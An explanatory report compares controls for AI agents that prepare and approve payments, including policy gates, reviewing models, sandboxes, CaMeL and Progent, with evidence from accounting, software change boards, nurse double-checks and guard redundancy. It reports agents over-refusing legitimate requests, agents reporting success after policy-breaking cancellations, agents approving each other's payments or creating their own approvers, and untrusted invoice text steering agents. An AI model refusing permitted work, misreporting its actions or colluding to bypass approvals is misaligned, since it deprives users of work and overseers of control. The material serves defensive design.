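Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, directly compared a gate with a reviewing model. For the gate, they used a language model to translate an airline's written policy into ten fixed rules, which they tested on 250 simulated customer-service conversations. The reviewing model read the whole conversation before each change to a booking.

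| | Policy gate | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for review | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Tasks completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. The gate took about three millionths of a second per decision, so the agent's own work took nearly all of the 21.3 seconds. When Yu and colleagues ran the reviewer on a smaller local model, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's.

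A gate that looks up live records takes longer, but still much less time than a model. He and Yu's *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a system that checks proposed changes to cloud servers, added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

In the single-author preprint *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) reports that the policy gate used no tokens, while three commercial models asked to make similar decisions cost an average of $0.22 per decision. At that price, reviewing 10,000 payments a month would cost about $2,200, though the most expensive model cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. The gate's main cost is the labour of writing and maintaining its rules, which hardly depends on the number of payments.

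The gate is also more consistent than a model, because it gives the same answer whenever the action, the records and the rules are the same. Jing asked each model to judge the same cases five times, with the randomness setting at zero, and the five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An approver this inconsistent is hard to audit, and a preparer might eventually get a refused payment through by resubmitting it.

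A small classifier, a model that outputs only a verdict, falls between the two. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a full language model as the judge of an office agent's actions. Review took 1.33 seconds per task with the classifier and 4.80 with the language model. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks under the classifier and 57 under the language model, a difference that could be due to chance. The test can't show which judge protects better, because even without a guard the agent broke no rules that the test could detect.

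Classifiers also don't follow a changed rule as reliably as a program does. When Hu and colleagues shortened the permitted time for keeping data from 90 days to 30, one of the classifier's two outputs still marked all six newly forbidden cases as compliant, while the other got all six right. Making the same change in a policy gate would mean editing one number, as would correcting the $50,000 invoice limit that should have been $25,000.

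### Refusals and mistaken rules

*ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that a gate's fixed rule makes its decisions predictable, but predictability doesn't prove that the rule is correct or complete.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate policies into rules. One policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that look up customers, so no conversation could get past the start. They found defects in how the rules were built in 36.7% of the proposed airline rules and 13.2% of those for an online shop. In a separate test without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

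An ordinary program caught those defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it couldn't catch a misreading of the policy. The airline forbade flight changes on its cheapest tickets but allowed cabin upgrades, and the gate refused both. Comparing the gate's rules with a set written by hand didn't reveal the mistake, because both sets contained it. Shared errors are therefore a problem for rules as well as for reviewers.

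Rules can also be correct but too narrow. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. This rule blocked a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. The task completion rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with 16 different tasks the drop could be chance. An accounts-payable department would have the same problem with every new supplier, unless someone verified the account details and entered them first.

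Jing reports that 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) failed under a policy gate combined with a sandbox. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed the agent to write to fewer folders than the gate did. Matching the two settings could remove such refusals. The gate itself refused none of the 54 tasks, but this count treats every request for human approval as granted, so it leaves out the time people would spend answering. Jing also found that the combination prevented dangerous actions far more often than instructions to a model did.

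Relying on the agent to obey the policy produces refusals too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its instructions, and the model refused about 9% of legitimate requests. It still took forbidden actions in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them, compared with more than 98% without the policy. The instructions therefore helped, but they were no substitute for a control outside the model.

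### What each control can detect

A gate is most useful against an action that breaks a clear rule without causing a visible fault. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls the result a silent wrong state. For example, an airline agent cancels a booking against policy, the booking system accepts the command, and the agent reports success. With one inexpensive agent, 78% of the observed failures were of this kind. A gate can check the command against the database and block it. But gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules, so a company should find out which actions its payment system already blocks before paying for a gate.

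In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the gate cut the share of changes that broke an encoded rule from 66.3% to 2.6%. The share of conversations that succeeded without breaking an encoded rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. The compiler had drawn rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy, and a violation of an unencoded clause would have counted as compliance in these figures.

A sandbox limits which files, networks and commands are available to the process a request starts, regardless of the request's purpose. This helps when a harmless-looking request starts a harmful program. But a sandbox doesn't control how the process uses the access it has, so an agent with legitimate access to the bank's payment service can send the wrong amount even from a perfect sandbox.

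The table applies these differences to the invoice process.

| Error | Policy gate | Sandbox | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement's approval is missing | Stops it if a rule requires the approval | No effect | May notice |
| The preparer tries to connect to the bank | Stops it if the request passes through the gate | Stops it | No effect unless the system asks for its consent |
| The invoice describes work that the contract excludes | No effect without a rule for that contract | No effect | May notice if it reads the contract |
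| The payment limit in the rules is out of date | Enforces the wrong limit | No effect | May notice if it reads the current policy |

A program can replace a second agent only for checking conditions that someone can list in advance and that the company's records can confirm. Using the program first also makes the second agent cheaper to run, because the agent reads only the payments that pass the rules and still need judgement.

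### Planning before reading the invoice

Some designs go further and prevent untrusted text from steering the agent at all. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits the work between two models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that specifies every step. The second model reads the invoices or emails but has no tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a policy before each tool call. Text hidden in an invoice may still produce a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

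The drawback is that the planner must anticipate everything. If an invoice refers to a letter about a change of company name, an ordinary agent would look for the letter, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to this early commitment. They measured the loss with five models on industrial maintenance tasks and on a mix of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

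| Model | Maintenance, without CaMeL | Maintenance, with CaMeL | Office and other, without CaMeL | Office and other, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

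The office figures for Fable 5 exclude the more than half of tasks that it refused for safety reasons. On the maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better planners seem to lose less, but Fable 5, a strong model, still lost 21.4 points on these tasks.

Other measurements vary widely. Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 points from CaMeL's original evaluation. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a CaMeL agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) puts CaMeL's success rate at 31.0% overall and at zero for three agents that did shopping, programming and everyday tasks, because the planner couldn't turn those tasks into a complete plan. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a common failure in which the agent retrieved the right documents and then stopped before finishing the job. Unfinished jobs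 like these partly explain why such an agent makes few wrong payments.

Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for ordinary tools, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), and about half of the planned steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose each step as it goes, as usual, but controls its permissions. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what values. A program then checks every call against the rules. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones forbade. If they would, they need approval,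 which a company can reserve for a person; otherwise they take effect at once.

Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests widened the agent's permissions, so a human approving only those would review a small share of the updates. The loss in completed tasks is less certain. Yu and colleagues quote an earlier version of the Progent paper, in which success fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. When they ran Progent on 16 banking tasks with a small open model, success fell from 79.2% to 62.5%, a loss of 16.7 points (95% interval 4.2 to 31.2). In *SecureClaw*, Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. A company with a capable model and predictable tasks might lose only a few points with either design, but it would have to measure the loss on its own invoices.

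### When agents approve one another

Jing cites an industry analysis which warns that agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through each other.

Suppose a company has five identical agents that can each prepare and approve payments, and it requires that one agent prepare each payment and another approve it. If agents A and B approve each other's payments and both have instructions to clear the backlog, neither has much reason to refuse. The separation is weaker still if the preparing agent can create its own approver, because it then chooses who approves the payment and writes that agent's instructions. The separation can weaken in these ways without any agent intending fraud. AuthorityLens would still count two participants per payment, so a company must also check whether one participant can create, instruct or replace the other.

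The first protection is to give each agent its own identity and record who created it. The system should then reject an approval from any agent that the preparer created or controls. A rule that nobody may approve a payment they prepared is not enough, since two agents can obey it and still approve each other's work. It is safer to let each agent either prepare payments or approve them, but not both. Amazon's L3M already lets an agent pass on only the permissions it holds, so a preparer that can't approve payments couldn't create an agent that can. A company with no independent approver would need a compensating control, such as later review by the owner.

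Credentials have to enforce the same division. Only the paying program should hold the bank credential, and it should pay only with a valid approval. In Jing's design, an approval works once and contains a digital fingerprint of exactly what the approver saw, and a request that nobody answers in time counts as refused. For the $45,000 invoice, the paying program would recompute the fingerprint just before the transfer. If the account number had changed since the approval, the fingerprints would differ and the payment would stop. A second transfer would fail because the first had used up the approval.

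Messages between agents need the same care. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that securing each agent separately with CaMeL did not secure the whole system, because one agent could pass on untrusted text that the next accepted as an instruction. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the record of where the data came from. An approver should therefore take its instructions from the company and treat the preparer's summary as a claim to check. The extra separation lowered success by a further 3.2 points on the maintenance tasks and by about 8 points on the others. Shi and colleagues instead apply one set of rules to all the agents, so an agent gains nothing by passing a request to another.

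Logs can't prevent mutual approval, but the company can use them to detect it. They should record who created each agent, who prepared and approved each payment, what the approver saw and what the program then did. In He and Yu's logs, each entry stores a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later change breaks the link between them. The company can then count how often the same two agents approve each other's payments and how often either refuses.

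The log also has to keep every record when several processes write to it at once. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns ended the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

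## What does separation of duties in finance show about size?

Clerks were approving one another's payments long before software agents could, but many small firms have had too few clerks to separate duties. Accounting therefore has a long record of what separation costs firms of different sizes and what goes wrong without it.

### The four duties

Accountants divide a transaction into four duties. Authorization means approving the transaction. Custody means controlling the asset, such as cash, stock or access to the bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation means comparing the books with outside evidence, usually a bank statement, and explaining any difference.

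| Duties in the same hands | Fraud this allows | Mistake likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization and custody | Sending money to a friend's company | Paying one invoice twice |
| Custody and recording | Taking cash and changing the books to match | Miscounting cash and recording the wrong figure |
| Authorization and recording | Approving a personal purchase and booking it as office repairs | Misreading a contract and charging the wrong project |
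| Custody and reconciliation | Taking money and reporting that the bank statement agrees | Sending a transfer to the wrong account |
| Recording and reconciliation | Making a false entry and explaining away the difference | Typing $4,500 for $5,400 and overlooking it again |

In the three-role invoice process, the approver authorizes payments and the paying program has custody of the money, but nobody reconciles the records. If a fault in the paying program sent $54,000 instead of $45,000, the preparer and the approver would both have done their jobs correctly, and the mistake would show only on the bank's statement. A fourth role with read-only access to the statement and the list of approved payments would find the mistake by comparing them, which an ordinary program can do.

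### How few people are enough?

Complete separation takes four people, but three are enough to keep the most dangerous combinations of duties apart. Custody, recording and reconciliation each need a different person, because anyone who holds two of these duties can cause a loss and hide it. The person who reconciles can also authorize. That person could approve a payment to a fictitious supplier, but a separate reconciler probably wouldn't catch this either, since the books and the bank statement would show the same amount.

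With two people, at least one dangerous combination of duties remains. In a typical small firm, the bookkeeper enters the invoices and prepares the payments, while the owner holds three duties: approving the payments, releasing the money and checking the bank statement. This hardly matters for theft if the owner would only be stealing from their own business, but it leaves lenders and other shareholders exposed. Nobody checks the owner's mistakes, either.

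A firm that can't manage even this needs compensating controls. The owner can read a full list of the month's transactions, ask for the documents behind a few of them, count the stock and compare it with the books, or repeat the bookkeeper's reconciliation. The bank can send its statements straight to the owner, so the bookkeeper can't alter them first. Compulsory holidays help too, because a fraud that needs constant concealment often comes to light when someone else does the job for two weeks.

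US regulators allow for such substitutes. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, recommended better guidance for smaller companies. In June 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, published guidance that lets each company evaluate its controls in a way that suits its circumstances. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for those companies' auditors, revised its auditing standard to match. Under the revised standard, when a small accounting staff limits the separation of duties, the auditor judges whether the company's alternative controls work.

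Most compensating controls detect a loss after it has happened, so their value depends on how much can go wrong between reviews. With monthly reviews, a bookkeeper who steals $4,000 a month takes $4,000 before the first review, while an agent that makes 10,000 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 wrong payments. If the owner instead reviewed a sample after every 200 payments, they could catch a recurring error after about two wrong payments. It is therefore better to schedule reviews of agents by number of actions than by date.

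### What internal control costs

The best cost data come from compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires the management of every public company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. It also requires the outside auditors of larger companies to test those controls and report on them. Compliance costs cover documentation, software and testing as well as separated duties, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of separation.

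GAO examined the subject again in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) and found that larger companies spend more on compliance in total but less in proportion to their size. The report cites a 2023 survey of more than 500 respondents by the consulting firm Protiviti. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. On those averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue might spend 10 cents per $100 of revenue, and one with $20 billion about 1 cent. Average spending also rose with the number of locations, from about $700,000 for companies with one to about $1.6 million for those with ten or more.

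The gap was already wide in the law's early years. GAO's 2006 report put median audit fees at $1.14 per $100 of revenue for the smallest public companies and $0.13 for the largest. At those rates, a company with $20 million in revenue would pay $228,000, and a company with 250 times that revenue ($5 billion) would pay $6.5 million, about 28 times as much.

The main reason is that much of the work doesn't grow with the business. Whether a company makes 500 payments a year or 50,000, someone has to set up the accounts, test the arrangement and write down who may approve a payment. A clerk who costs $50,000 a year and only checks payments adds $100 to each payment at 500 a year and $1 at 50,000. According to GAO, large companies can also afford better control systems, which reduce the auditor's work, while a small company's auditor may have to test more.

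Auditors rarely bill separately for testing controls, so GAO measured how total audit fees changed when a company lost its exemption from the outside test. In a random sample of 98 companies, the median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a separate calculation that adjusted for revenue, companies subject to the test paid 19% more than exempt ones. GAO cautions that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

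Individual companies can face much larger increases. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Costs that look fixed can also rise over time. A member of another company's audit committee said that the hours the auditor spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, out of proportion to the company's growth. The oversight board's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

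### Where the law draws the line

Congress and the SEC have responded to these costs by exempting smaller companies from the outside test. They measure size mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Company | Outside audit of controls |
|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Exempt |
| Float from $75 million to below $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Exempt |
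| Float from $75 million to below $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required |
| Emerging growth company (recently listed, revenue below $1.235 billion) | Exempt for up to five years |

The first part of section 404 requires management at every public company, even the smallest, to assess the company's controls. The exemption removes only the second part, which requires an independent check. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require permission limits and logs at every size, but a separate reviewer only above some threshold.

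In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (May 2026), the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion and giving newly listed companies at least five years before the requirement could apply. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, reports that the SEC estimates 26.7% of registered companies would become exempt. The SEC expects each to save an average of 375 hours of staff time and $202,500 in outside fees per annual report. Those fees are about 20 cents per $100 of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, and 1 cent for a company with $2 billion.

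The SEC accepts that the change would probably make some financial statements less reliable. It defends the change by noting that the companies below the new threshold, about 81% of the total, hold only 6.5% of the market's public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make exemption the norm for public companies.

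The old thresholds still applied in early December 2026. The formal comment period ended on July 20, but the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, said in September that the SEC was still accepting comments. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, said adoption was likely in the first half of 2027 at the earliest.

A company could apply the SEC's reasoning to its agent's payments. If the largest fifth of payments carried 93.5% of the money, a reviewer that read only those would cover nearly all the value for about a fifth of the cost of reading every payment. But a limit per payment is easier to get around than a limit per company, because a supplier can split one $45,000 invoice into five smaller ones. Such a limit would also miss a change to a supplier's account number, which has no dollar amount.

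It is hard to tell whether the current threshold is in the right place. GAO reproduces SEC figures on material restatements, in which a company corrects a serious error in accounts it has already published. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies issued one each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed the outside test and 1.5% of the largest. Emerging growth companies, which are exempt and mostly young, had the highest rate at 4.0%. The similar rates for small exempt companies and mid-sized companies suggest that the exemption did little harm, but companies restate only the errors that somebody finds, and fewer people are looking at an exempt company. By 2023, exempt companies accounted for 62% of restatements but made up about half of filers.

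The outside test also misses many weak controls. GAO cites a 2023 study which found that, among companies that later had to restate their accounts, only 34% had received an unfavourable opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had told investors that controls at the other 66% were sound, and revised those opinions after the problem became public.

### How much fraud costs organisations of different sizes

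The largest source of data on fraud losses is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for, from 143 countries and territories.

| Employees | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | $126,000 | $1,307,000 |
| 100 to 999 | $110,000 | $1,637,000 |
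| 1,000 to 9,999 | $100,000 | $1,456,000 |
| 10,000 or more | $123,000 | $1,522,000 |

The smallest organisations have the highest median loss, which ACFE emphasises, but they also have the lowest average loss, because very large frauds are more common in larger organisations. Measuring size by revenue also reverses the order of the medians. Organisations with less than $50 million in revenue lost a median of $100,000, and those with $1 billion or more lost $145,000. The safer reading is that the typical loss in a single case varies little with an organisation's size, so it does much more harm to a small organisation. A loss of $100,000 is 1% of annual revenue for a $10 million company and 0.01% for a $1 billion company.

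Losses depended far more on the fraudster's authority than on the employer's size. Ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000, managers $125,000, and owners and executives $475,000. Part of that gap reflects the type of fraud, since senior people are more often involved in falsifying financial statements, the costliest kind. Even so, the gap supports measuring an agent's scale by what its permissions allow as well as by the size of the company that runs it.

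The frauds that separated duties should prevent also made up a larger share of cases at small organisations. Billing schemes, such as invoices from fictitious suppliers, appeared in 28% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 18% at larger ones. For tampering with cheques and other payments, the figures were 18% and 8%.

ACFE compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 anti-fraud controls. The 18 include several common compensating controls but not separation of duties.

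| Control | Median loss without it | Median loss with it | Had it, under 100 employees | Had it, 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $186,000 | $84,000 | 41% | 79% |
| Monitoring of transaction data | $150,000 | $70,000 | 17% | 58% |
| Code of conduct | $200,000 | $100,000 | 57% | 95% |
| Surprise audits | $149,000 | $74,000 | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $128,000 | $65,000 | 8% | 32% |
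| Outside audit of internal controls | $150,000 | $100,000 | 30% | 83% |

Nobody assigned these controls at random, and organisations that have them differ in other ways from those that don't, so the first row doesn't prove that management review saves $102,000 per fraud. Organisations with a code of conduct, for example, lost half as much as those without one, even though a code can't stop a payment. Much of that difference probably comes from better management in general, and the same may be true of the other rows. Size alone is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, because median losses differ so little between small and large organisations.

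ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025, and they had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a control prevented, so the comparison doesn't measure prevention. A control that uncovers many small frauds can also lower the median loss by adding small cases to the sample, even if it saves no money.

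The most serious gap for a break-even calculation is that the survey can't show how many frauds or mistakes a company should expect in a year, because it takes one case from each investigator. ACFE reports that investigators estimate the annual loss to fraud at 5% of revenue, but that is an opinion about organisations in general, not a count. The data also cover only deliberate fraud, so they don't measure the cost of honest mistakes.

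### What changes when the clerk is software

An extra software role has no salary, which removes the largest fixed cost of separating duties among people. The clerk in the earlier example cost $100 per payment at 500 payments a year. At $0.22 per decision, the average price Jing reported for commercial models, reviewing those 500 payments would cost $110 a year. Even if the company spent another $5,000 a year maintaining the role's identity, permissions and log, the total would be about $10 per payment.

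People would still have to deal with the reviewer's objections. If 5% of payments were wrong, a reviewer with the detection and false-alarm rates that Luo and colleagues measured would object to about 62 of the 500 payments. If each objection took a person 15 minutes to resolve, that would add about 15.5 hours a year, a small fraction of a clerk's job. A firm with one bookkeeper could therefore separate duties in a way that used to require a larger staff. The thresholds in the Sarbanes-Oxley rules reflect what accountants and auditors cost, so a company shouldn't copy them for agents.

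The benefit may also be smaller, since copies of one model may share errors. Collusion is a closer comparison from finance. Two or more people acted together in 49% of the cases in ACFE's data. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. These figures are consistent with separation limiting what one person can steal, though larger schemes may need more people. Dishonest clerks have to find each other and risk discussing the scheme, while agents that share an error can fail together without any contact.

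Separating duties among people also works partly through deterrence. A clerk who knows that a colleague will examine the bank statement may decide not to steal. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to the police or other authorities. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and most of its errors aren't deliberate cheating that a threat could prevent. A company should therefore count only the wrong payments that a software reviewer stops, with no added benefit for deterrence.

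Employees also protect an office by noticing signs of fraud, even when checking is not their job. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Colleagues notice that an invoice looks odd or that someone has become unusually close to a supplier, but an approving agent sees only the proposal and the records it has permission to open. Suppliers and customers, who provided almost a third of the tips, can still complain, so a company that replaces clerks with agents needs to make sure those complaints reach a person.

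Deliberate fraud is still possible when agents do the work, because people configure them. An employee who can edit the instructions and permissions of the preparing, approving and paying roles can arrange a false payment alone, however well those roles are separated. That employee resembles the executives in ACFE's data, who could override controls that bound everyone else. Separation of duties then applies to the people who configure the agents. One person can control the approver's settings and another the payer's. The owner, who should receive the log of changes directly, can check what each of them has altered.

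## When does a second checker help in software, medicine and other operations?

Having one person check another's changes to an agent's settings helps only if the checker notices what is wrong. Software companies and hospitals have used second checkers for decades, and researchers there have compared the errors that get through with and without a second check.

### Approval boards in software

Many companies require a change advisory board, a panel from outside the team that wrote the change, to approve any significant software change before release. The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey by a research group at Google Cloud. Almost 1,000 people who work with software reported how quickly their teams released changes and how often a change damaged the service and needed repair. DORA sorted the teams into four groups, and the table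 shows the best and the worst.

| | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Several a day | One every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | A week to a month |
| Changes that fail | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, although preventing such failures is the reason for having a board. The data instead supported the idea that extra approvals slow releases down, so teams save up their changes into larger batches, which fail more often.

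The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance. It collected data at only one point in time, and companies often add approvals because their releases keep failing, as DORA points out. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and other respondents, so the sample probably over-represents companies that already release in small, frequent steps. The link between approval and performance also had weaker statistical support than most others in DORA's model. It was significant at the 0.05 level, while most of the others were significant at the 0.001 level.

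DORA instead recommends peer review, in which a teammate approves each change, but didn't test it on its own. DORA measured whether people understood how to get a change approved, and those who did were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) gives similar evidence second-hand. It reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and that some firms rejected none in 2019. A board that rejects nothing all year delays every good change without blocking any bad ones. Still, approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly everything is sound, and people may prepare more carefully when they expect questions.

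*Streamlining change approval*, DORA's guidance based on the same survey, suggests that the results were poor because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends automated tests for changes in general and extra scrutiny for those that look risky. DORA's 2019 report also describes a program that acts as a policy gate alongside a human reviewer. This program blocks any change that would raise computing costs past a threshold, even after a colleague has approved it.

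The survey predates today's coding agents. An agent can write changes faster than a teammate can read them, so peer review of its work could cause the same queues as a board does.

### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives part of the answer, for example by naming the drug and asking the second nurse to confirm it.

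In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses a second person had checked. Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and let nurses decide whether to check the rest.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
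| Doses with a complete second check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent checks among these | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

The rates are high partly because any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules, apart from timing, counted as an error. Where policy required a check, the adjusted odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that got one, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of those doses lacked a complete check, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Nurses carried out so few independent checks that the result is almost no evidence about them.

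Optional checks did better, with odds of an error 29% lower (interval 5% to 46%). Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, which suggests that they asked when they were unsure. A colleague who knows about the doubt has something specific to look for. However, the checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses were also less likely to be doing two tasks at once when they asked.

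A check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, required checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year. A hundred optional checks would take about 10.7 hours. If they accounted for the whole difference of eight errors, avoiding each error took about 1.3 hours of the second nurse's time.

In an older trial on an Australian geriatric unit, double-checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, so it took about 1,160 checks to avoid one error. At 5.5 minutes each, Sydney's average for drugs not given into a vein, those checks would take about 107 hours. The trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes, so it probably missed many errors, and 107 hours is probably an overestimate. Even so, a few minutes of checking prevents far fewer errors where errors are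 rare.

Reviews find little firm evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) covers only three quantitative studies. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

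The most direct evidence on independence comes from a trial in that review, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Pairs who had to double-check caught a planted wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the others, and a planted wrong drug 100% of the time, compared with 54%. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed checks did. But the double-checked drug was insulin and the other was a sedative, so the difference between the two groups may have arisen because nurses were warier of insulin.

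Other simulations show that a check can take place and achieve nothing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, which was the item completed most often.

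The causes are mostly practical. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also cautions that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. Likewise, a log of an agent's approvals doesn't show that its checks were independent.

### Can an extra guard make a site less safe?

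After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger. An added guard might be working for the attackers and disable the whole force from within, which is a common-mode error. Guards may also shirk because they expect a colleague to be watching. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

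Some evidence supports the worry about insiders. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. A guard usually holds keys, so each new guard is another person who could steal. An approver that can refuse a payment but can't make one doesn't add this risk.

Shirking is easier to put into numbers. If each of n guards has a chance e of stopping an attack, and they act independently, the chance that at least one stops it is

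1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines what happens when each guard's effectiveness, e, falls as the force grows. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed fraction. The formula gives these results.

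| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every column, even in Sagan's. It would do harm only if shirking cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%, because two guards at 50% also stop 75% of attacks. Bunn notes that no public data show how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* found that common-mode errors could make added guards backfire and that shirking made this worse, while overcompensation alone did not have that effect. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so the size of the effects remains unknown.

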